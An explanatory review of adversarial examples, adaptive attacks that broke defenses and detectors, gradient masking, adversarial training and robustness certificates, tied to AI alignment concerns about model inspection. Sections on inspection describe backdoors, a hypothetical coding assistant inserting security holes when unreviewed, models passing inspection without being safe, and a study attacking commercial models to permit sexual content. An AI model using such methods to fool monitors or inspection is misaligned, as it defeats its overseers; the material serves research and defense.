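# The adversarial-examples arms race and worst-case thinking about model inspection

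## Adversarial examples, model inspection and the worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker alters each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had identified the object correctly now misidentifies it, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied such inputs intensively since 2013, as a security problem and as evidence about what neural networks learn.

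Model inspection, a separate line of work, means judging a model from its internals or its written reasoning, not only from its final outputs. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, hope that inspection will reveal dangerous behavior before it does harm. In both model inspection and research on adversarial examples, a method can work on typical cases and still fail when something searches for the exceptions.

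### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. For a grayscale image, x is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to compute a probability for each label, then returns the most probable one. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's weights. The intermediate values that the layers compute for a particular input are its activations.

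The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how bad the network's answer is when the correct label is y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives y. If that probability is 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Training lowers the loss over many examples. At each step, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

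The calculation used to train the classifier can also be applied to an image's pixels while the weights stay fixed. The gradient then shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. An attacker who adjusts the pixels to raise the loss makes the classifier worse on that image.

### The discovery

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first research on them to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter while leaving it readable. Spammers were doing much the same in practice by misspelling incriminating words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they moved their text into images, and once filters learned to read the images, they added noise to them. Biggio and Roli call this an arms race, in which each side adapts to the other. In *Evasion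 attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) turned the spammers' trial and error into a general procedure that follows the gradient of the classifier's score until a malicious file is classified as harmless. They used it to evade detectors of malware in PDF files, including neural networks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues drew wide attention with a result on image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the network give that label. They couldn't find the smallest change exactly, so they approximated it with a standard gradient-based optimizer. This worked on every network and every image they tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading network, labeled every altered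 image an ostrich. They named these altered images adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared adversarial changes with random noise, using images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused it to misclassify 5% of the images. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable to people, about half were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling seldom hits but optimization finds easily. Networks with a different design or entirely separate training data also misclassified many of the altered images, so an accident of one training run could not explain the errors.

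A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step with the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. A change of 0.25 per pixel, which is visible but leaves the digits readable to people, raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images still left the error on adversarial examples between 86% and 90%, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

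The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used freely available vision models to compute altered images, then showed them to commercial systems whose weights they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They deliberately used only basic attack techniques, known for about a decade. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify a person or allow sexual content, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%.

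### Threat models and two kinds of risk

Whether a classifier is secure depends on what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want to cause any error or one specific wrong label. They may know every weight ("white-box" access) or see only the answers the model returns ("black-box" access). Their capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how much they can change the input. Without a threat model, the paper argues, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who can change the whole image can always succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 talk by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, gives an example of a properly stated claim: the classifier is robust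 to changes of less than 5 in Euclidean distance, given an attacker with white-box knowledge.

A threat model of this kind makes it possible to write down what robustness is. Ordinary machine learning aims at a low average-case risk, the expected loss over inputs x and their correct labels y:

average-case risk = E [ L(f(x), y) ]

For the adversarial setting, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker add a change d to each input before the model sees it. If |d| stands for the largest change to any single pixel and e for the attacker's budget, then

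worst-case risk = E [ max over |d| ≤ e of L(f(x + d), y) ]

Attacking a model means solving the inner maximization, which is finding the allowed change that does the most damage. Defending it by training means choosing weights that keep that maximum low. The formula for worst-case risk differs from the one for average-case risk only by this maximization, but that makes worst-case risk harder to measure. A few thousand random test images give a good estimate of average-case risk, but no sample can cover the possible changes to an image, which span as many dimensions as the image has pixels. An attack finds a damaging change but perhaps not the worst one, so it gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and an upper bound requires a proof. A defense that survives the known attacks may therefore still fall to a better one, as most defenses of the period did.

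The formula takes the worst case only over small changes d and averages over the inputs x, so a model could have a low worst-case risk and still fail badly on a few unusual inputs. It also leaves out attackers who rotate the image, stick a label on the object or submit a completely unusual input. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-change threat models match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

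### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues showed for linear models that the gap between random and chosen changes follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier for 10,000-pixel images multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Each pixel then shifts the score up or down by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

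If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel. The typical size of the total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can lower every pixel with a positive weight and raise every pixel with a negative one. The shifts then add up, and the score falls by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. In general, a change chosen this way shifts the score by e × m × n, where e is the size of the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels.

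Suppose the original image scores 3, a fairly safe "cat". Random changes leave the score between about 2.8 and 3.2, while the chosen change takes it to −7. A chosen change of just over 0.003 per pixel, less than one brightness step, would be enough to flip the answer. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel would flip it less than once in 10^190 tries, because their combined effect would have to land thirty standard deviations from its average. The attacker can find the right change with very little work. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, and an attacker who sees only the score can recover their signs in 10,000 trials by nudging one pixel at a time.

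A rare failure can thus be easy to find for someone who searches for it. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about testing in general: if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while a capable adversary may go straight to it. But the searcher needs feedback on whether each change helps or hurts. In the example, this feedback is available for every pixel. A failure that depends on an exact secret phrase may give none until the whole phrase is in place.

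Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of their fragility this arithmetic explains. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are markedly less linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a newer explanation. It estimates the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while a network remains confident of its label. For small color images, each made of 3,072 numbers, a standard network allowed about 3,060 such directions, whereas natural photographs of one kind of object vary in roughly 20. If the set of images that a network labels "cat" fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies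 close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust. Under either account, Szegedy and colleagues' finding still holds that chosen changes affect a network far more than random ones, and that finding is what matters here.

### Looking inside a model

An inspection tool is any method for judging a model by more than its outputs. Five kinds recur in the debate.

- Feature attribution estimates which parts of an input, such as which pixels or words, were responsible for a given output.
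- Feature visualization uses the gradient to construct an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or group of neurons, as a picture of what that part of the network responds to.
- A detector on activations, often called a probe, is a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's activations whether some concept is present, for instance whether a statement is false.
- Circuit analysis looks for the subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task and tries to describe what each of them contributes.
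- Reading written reasoning means checking the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers, its "chain of thought", for signs of misbehavior.

Some of these tools work much like the attacks. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that researchers who only optimize an image to excite a neuron get noise and meaningless fine patterns, which are in effect adversarial examples. To get recognizable pictures, they have to add constraints that favor natural-looking images. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a probe detects a correlation, so it can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the model's output. The same review says that circuit descriptions can approximate a network well on average over a task but poorly on individual inputs. Written reasoning is the easiest of the five tools to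 use, since anyone can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that models that exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data often say so openly in their reasoning, which could let a monitor catch more than it would by watching actions alone. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that readable reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behavior.

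Alignment researchers most want these tools to find malign failures, in which a model uses its competence against its overseers' interests rather than merely making a mistake. The usual adversarial example is a mistake by this definition. Zhang and colleagues stress that the models they fooled stayed helpful and honest about what they wrongly perceived. A coding assistant would fail malignly if it wrote sound programs whenever someone would review them and inserted a security hole when nobody would. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda from work at OpenAI, describes a worry similar to the one about classifiers, that a model may perform well on its training data but still behave unacceptably on some input once in use.

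Behavioral tests can miss a failure if the condition that triggers it is too rare for a tester to hit by chance, or impossible to stage, as it may be when the trigger is the real absence of oversight. The clearest case is a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that a secret trigger in the input switches on. A tester who does not know the trigger sees only a well-behaved model. An inspector might do better, because the mechanism that responds to the trigger is always present in the weights, and a tool that recognized it would make guessing the trigger unnecessary.

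Between about 2014 and 2020, attackers who knew how a defense worked broke most of the proposed defenses against adversarial examples, while defenses with mathematical proofs held but advanced slowly. Some alignment theorists came to expect inspection tools to fail in a similar way, with models under optimization pressure passing inspection without being safe. Optimization pressure here means any process that favors models for passing a test, whether or not they have the property it tests for. In this comparison, the inspection tool corresponds to the defended classifier, and the attacker corresponds to the process that shapes the model, or to the model itself.

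## How adaptive attacks broke heuristic defenses

The evidence for a heuristic defense is that it has survived the attacks tried so far, but nobody has proved that other attacks will fail. The decisive test is an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one that someone builds after the designers have fixed every detail of the defense, using full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then repair the defense, the next adaptive attack has to account for the repair. The attacker has the easier task because one working method is enough, while the defender has to show that no method works.

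Researchers mostly tested these attacks and defenses on three public image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

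### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the first defenses that seemed to work. It changes the last step of a classifier, which turns a raw score for each label (a "logit", z) into a probability:

probability of label i = e^(z_i / T) / sum over all labels j of e^(z_j / T)

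The number T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. The designers trained a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and recorded its probabilities for every training image. They then trained a second network of the same size, also at the high temperature, to reproduce those probabilities, and set T back to 1 to use it. On one network, this cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to less than 0.5%. The designers attributed the gain to a drop in the gradients that attackers use, by a factor of 10^30. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

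That same month Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at Berkeley, broke the defense. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they slightly modified a standard attack and made the network give the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), followed in August and introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. All three succeeded on every image tested.

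The longer paper also explains why the earlier attacks had failed. A network that trains at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. If a wrong label's logit is normally 5 below the right one's, its probability is roughly e^(−5), or 0.7%. After distillation the gap is 500 and the probability is about 10^(−217). The common 32-bit number format cannot represent anything that small, so the probability is rounded to zero, and so is the gradient. The attack then has no direction to follow, although the adversarial examples still exist. Dividing the logits by T before computing probabilities made one of the old attacks work again. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

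They also varied the temperature, T. Raising it from 1 to 100 cut the older attack's success rate on digits from 91% to 0.5%, but with one of the new attacks, they found no relation between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network (the correlation was −0.05). The defense had blocked particular attacks but left the network about as fragile as before. The average change needed, in Euclidean distance, was 2.2 on digits and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 for an undefended network.

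### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of labeling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three attackers. The first attacker did not know that a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how the defenders had trained it but could not see the finished detector. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had.

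Three methods used a second neural network, or an extra output of the first, to recognize adversarial examples. On digits, two of them caught at least 98% of examples from an attacker who was not trying to evade them. To evade a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function. If Z_1 to Z_10 are the classifier's logits and D(x) is positive when the detector reports an adversarial image, they added an eleventh score:

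Z_11(x) = (D(x) + 1) × the largest of Z_1(x) to Z_10(x)

The eleventh score is the highest if the detector raises an alarm, and otherwise an ordinary label has the highest score. An image that gives a wrong ordinary label the highest score therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, and an attacker can search for one with a standard gradient attack. This worked every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

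The third method is closest to model inspection, because its detector reads the classifier's activations from an inner layer. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. When an attacker unaware of the detector used the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. It failed completely against the fully informed attacker, who had to change images 34% more, though the changes were still invisible. Hiding the detector's weights helped little. On digits, examples computed against a similar detector trained on different data fooled the hidden one 84% of the time, and 98% after the attackers enlarged the changes somewhat.

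Several other detectors relied on statistical traits that Carlini and Wagner traced to the dataset or the attack rather than to adversarial examples in general. One detector broke each image into patterns of variation and checked for unusual use of the least important ones, which adversarial MNIST digits showed. In MNIST, those patterns describe the image border, which is almost always pure black and which standard attacks happen to brighten slightly. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared. Another detector measured how close an image's activations were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

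The most resistant method ran the network many times while switching off random neurons, and rejected images on which the answers disagreed. The first informed attack failed. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a working defense. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed versions of the random network and searched for a change that fooled all of them at once. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be five times as large as before, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten methods that they had not completely broken.

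### Three kinds of gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, in which a defense hides the slope that attacks follow without removing the inputs that the model gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They covered all nine papers that claimed security against an attacker with white-box access and offered no proof, leaving out two with certificates and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model stated in each paper.

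They distinguished three ways in which a defense can spoil the gradient.

A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 changes nothing, and the code only jumps somewhere above 0.7. Because the slope is zero nearly everywhere, a gradient attack makes no progress, and an evaluator can mistake the stalled search for a working one that found no adversarial examples. The attackers ran the real encoding when computing the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but good enough to follow over many steps. If a defense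 cleans up an image before classification, the attacker can compute the gradient as though the cleaning did nothing, because the cleaned image resembles the original.

A *stochastic* gradient comes from a defense that makes random choices each time it runs, such as resizing the image by a random amount. An evaluator who computes the gradient for only one random choice sees the attack fail and credits the defense, but the attack failed because it was tuned to a choice the defense did not repeat. Expectation over Transformation fixes this by averaging the gradient over many random choices. The designers of the resizing defense had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced their network's accuracy to zero.

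*Vanishing or exploding* gradients arise when a defense runs a long chain of computations. The gradient of the chain is the product of the gradients of its steps, so a hundred steps that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about 10^30. PixelDefend runs such a chain when it uses a model of natural images to move each input toward a more probable picture before classifying it. Its designers thought the length of the chain ruled out a direct attack. The mistake is to treat a slow or unstable calculation as a barrier, because the attacker can replace it with an approximation or search over a different set of variables.

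The following table shows how far the reported figures fell. The rows for input transformations and random resizing are for ImageNet, and the others are for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit.

| Defense | Robust accuracy in the designers' tests | Robust accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
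| Input transformations (such as compressing or rebuilding the image) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | 47% |

Defense-GAN works much like PixelDefend. The attackers defeated it only partly, with a practical attack that fooled it on 45% of digits. They also showed that adversarial examples exist among the images Defense-GAN treats as natural, so a perfect version of the defense would have let them through. The practical attack fell short because the actual defense was imperfect.

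Gradient masking often shows in a defense's own published results. Adversarial examples computed on a different network cut the stronger thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who can see the weights can also use any attack that doesn't require them, so the white-box attack must have been working badly. Athalye and colleagues list similar contradictions: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, random changes to the input expose errors that the gradient attack misses, or allowing much larger perturbations barely helps the attack.

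### Why adversarial training survived in part

In adversarial training, an attack alters the images at every training step, and the network learns to label the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues used this method to look for weights that minimize the worst-case risk.

Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. It starts from a random point within the allowed range around the image. If a step takes a pixel beyond the limit, PGD sets it back to the limit, and then it computes a new gradient. In symbols, with a as the step size and e as the attacker's budget:

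next image = clip to within e of the original [ current image + a × sign(gradient of the loss) ]

The method depends on PGD finding changes close to the worst possible. The researchers tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that there might be rare, much worse points that such searches seldom find.

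Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. Networks trained on single-step attacks with a large budget learned to recognize the narrow set of images those attacks produce, and had no robustness against PGD. The size of the network mattered too. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image the same label, although they could learn the task well when trained on ordinary images.

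On CIFAR-10, the researchers' best network labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. A network of the same design with ordinary training labeled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. On digits, where an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the best network scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack. The researchers published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

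In their ICLR study, Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of adversarial training below what its paper claimed. They believed that the method does not mask gradients because their own gradient attacks on it sometimes succeeded and its designers had already run every check for masking that the study lists. Adversarial training removed some errors, which was all its designers claimed, while most of the other defenses at the conference had made errors harder to find. A second defense in the study, a variant of adversarial training, held up for the same reason. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at half the usual budget, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%.

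Even so, adversarial training without a certificate is a heuristic defense, and the original network still misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. On images of digits, accuracy dropped sharply once the allowed perturbation rose slightly above 0.3.

### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

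In response to the criticism, designers increasingly tested their own defenses with adaptive attacks. They had done so for almost none of the defenses in the 2017 study and about a third of those in the 2018 study, but by 2020 they did so for nearly all new ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the better testing had produced better defenses. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and reported every result. All thirteen were much less robust than claimed, and most were no more robust than an undefended baseline. The designers of twelve confirmed the results.

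The paper also gives the fullest account of how Carlini and his coauthors break a defense. They read the paper and the code, looking for reasons the original tests might have missed an attack. They write down hypotheses, such as that only one component of a complicated system matters. Then they build a loss function that rises as the attack gets closer to success, run the simplest gradient search that might work, and use its failures to revise the hypotheses. They needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defenses. Carlini and colleagues say that in the 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating their security.

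Some of the original tests stopped the attack too early. One defense combined several networks trained to disagree, and its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Restarting from several random points lowered it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack eventually brought it to zero.

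Another defense gave each label a code word and trained separate networks to predict its digits. The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.5 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues had pointed out, about a different paper, that an attacker with slightly more than that budget can turn any picture uniformly gray, which leaves nothing to classify. The designers still said that accuracy dropped rapidly to near zero as the budget grew, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. The defense did mask gradients, because its software contained a numerically unstable sequence of logarithms and exponentials. Tramèr and colleagues removed that sequence, strengthened the search for adversarial examples, and cut accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to under 5%.

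A third defense masked gradients on purpose. In each layer it kept only the largest activations and set the others to zero, so even a tiny change in the image made the network's scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained. As with thermometer encoding, the masking had kept the training attack from finding damaging examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

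Detectors failed the same way they had in 2017. One rejected images whose scores shifted too much under random noise, and its designers claimed it caught 71% of attacks. Standard attacks either stop just past the boundary between two labels, where noise easily changes the label back, or continue until the model is abnormally confident. The detector caught both. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector then caught at most 17% of the attacks, and none once they also accounted for the random noise.

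The hardest case was a defense whose designers "seemed to have done everything right", as Tramèr and colleagues put it. It used one adversarially trained detector per label. The designers' adaptive attack raised the scores of all the detectors for wrong labels, but an attacker has to fool only the detector for the label the classifier gives, so most of that effort was wasted. Targeting one label at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could lower these figures much further, because more steps and restarts changed them by only about one percentage point. Some of the thirteen ideas may therefore have had some value, but even careful designers overestimated it after testing with an attack built specifically for their own defense.

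### Rules for testing a defense

These studies led to rules that researchers now widely accept but do not always follow. Designers should state the threat model and make a claim precise enough to refute. They should assume that the attacker knows the defense, run attacks until more steps no longer improve them, and release their code. Athalye and colleagues observe that slowing the attacker down does not make a defense more robust, even if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Designers of detectors should also report how many ordinary images their detectors reject. Carlini and Wagner warn against testing on MNIST alone, since defenses that worked there often did nothing on CIFAR-10.

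Evaluators who test a defense with several attacks should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on the first half of the test images and another fools it on the second half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds, so robust accuracy is zero.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built this rule into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, one attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients. All the settings are fixed, so designers cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models on a public leaderboard. According to *Adversarial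 Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), such leaderboards made results comparable again partly by excluding defenses that are hard to evaluate, such as those with random components.

On this test, adversarial training has made steady progress. By 2024 the best networks kept roughly 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit, compared with about 46% for the 2017 network under PGD. They still misclassified about one attacked image in four, even though the task has only ten categories and tiny pictures. Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that this gap has narrowed since the early robust models but remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories.

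However, a fixed test cannot replace an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues give the reason as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is not robust. AutoAttack's creators had tried it on four of the thirteen defenses, and on two of them it only partly succeeded, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also does not apply directly to detectors. Carlini and colleagues likewise call their own checklist of common evaluation mistakes "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The attacks need checking too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes flaws in how researchers compare attacks and presents AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations by how well they expose a model's worst case.

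Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could evaluate every defense, but they had fixed programs like AutoAttack in mind. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) instead measures whether language models can write and run their own attacks on published image defenses. If models become good at this, designers will be able to get a competent adaptive attack without waiting for a specialist to write one.

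### Image defenses since 2024

New defenses have continued to fail in familiar ways. One 2024 proposal, "Ensemble everything everywhere", combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) that the defense's randomness and its way of combining answers severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The first version of the group's report had a bug that allowed changes to the image ten times larger than the defense's stated limit. They corrected it and added results from a second team that had tested the defense independently.

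Gradient masking can also occur without a deliberate defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied ordinary networks trained on images from voting ballots. Some became so confident in their answers that the computer rounded their gradients to zero, as it had with defensive distillation. These networks looked more robust to standard attacks than they really were until the researchers changed the attack's loss function.

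Retrospectives of the period are pessimistic. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* counts more than 50 defenses from top machine-learning venues that adaptive attacks have bypassed. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes progress as slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to images, and argues that defenses of language models are even harder to define, build and evaluate. In their 2026 study of commercial vision systems, Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training holds up against adaptive attacks but scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another. They know of no defense that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that deployed systems face.

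## What robustness certificates prove, and why they advanced slowly

An attack can only lower the robust accuracy that researchers measure for a defense, and the next attack may lower it further. A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set makes the model fail in a stated way. For image classifiers, the set usually contains every image within some distance e of a given image x, and the failure is a change of label. The proof then establishes that

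f(x') = f(x) for every x' within distance e of x

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier gives the same label to every image in a defined set, including any that a future attack might find. An attack that respects the threat model can only produce members of the set, so the attacker's skill, computing power and knowledge of the weights make no difference. To change the label, the attacker has to leave the set or exploit a mistake in the proof.

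*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that being robust and being provably robust are different properties. A network may resist every possible attack although nobody can prove it, and a fragile classifier may be easy to certify. For example, changing each pixel by just over 0.003 was enough to fool the linear "cat" classifier described earlier, but the same arithmetic proves that no change below 0.003 per pixel can flip its answer.

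Researchers measure distance in two main ways, by the largest change to any pixel or by Euclidean distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 steps per pixel lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image by that amount, for a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Knowing a radius in one measure therefore tells you little about the radius in the other.

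The standard score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate of the chosen radius. Some images without a certificate may be safe too, and some images that survive an attack may fall to a better one, so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A certificate is also useful when nobody knows whether an image has been altered. Suppose an attacker has moved a photograph by at most e, and the altered version has a certificate of radius e. The original lies within that radius, so the classifier must give both versions the same label, and the attack has failed. A system that flags every image without such a certificate will therefore catch every adversarial example that differs from its original by at most e, though it will also flag some harmless images.

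### Exact verification

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged (on) and replace a negative one with zero (off). Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard software can check whether any input in the set causes a failure. An exact verifier could check every combination this way, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

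The Reluplex verifier is designed to avoid checking most combinations of "on" and "off" ReLUs. It searches for an input that violates the desired property, temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have impossible values and then repairing them one at a time. It splits the search into "on" and "off" cases for a ReLU only after that ReLU has needed repair five times. As the search narrows the range of each value, many ReLUs turn out to be always on or always off. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The search ends when it finds a counterexample or reaches a contradiction in every case. The contradictions prove that the property holds.

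Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network took in five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. The designers hoped the networks, which needed less than 3 megabytes of memory, could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network had only 300 ReLUs, but because each ReLU can be active or inactive, there are about 10^90 possible combinations. Reluplex proved a property about the networks' advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

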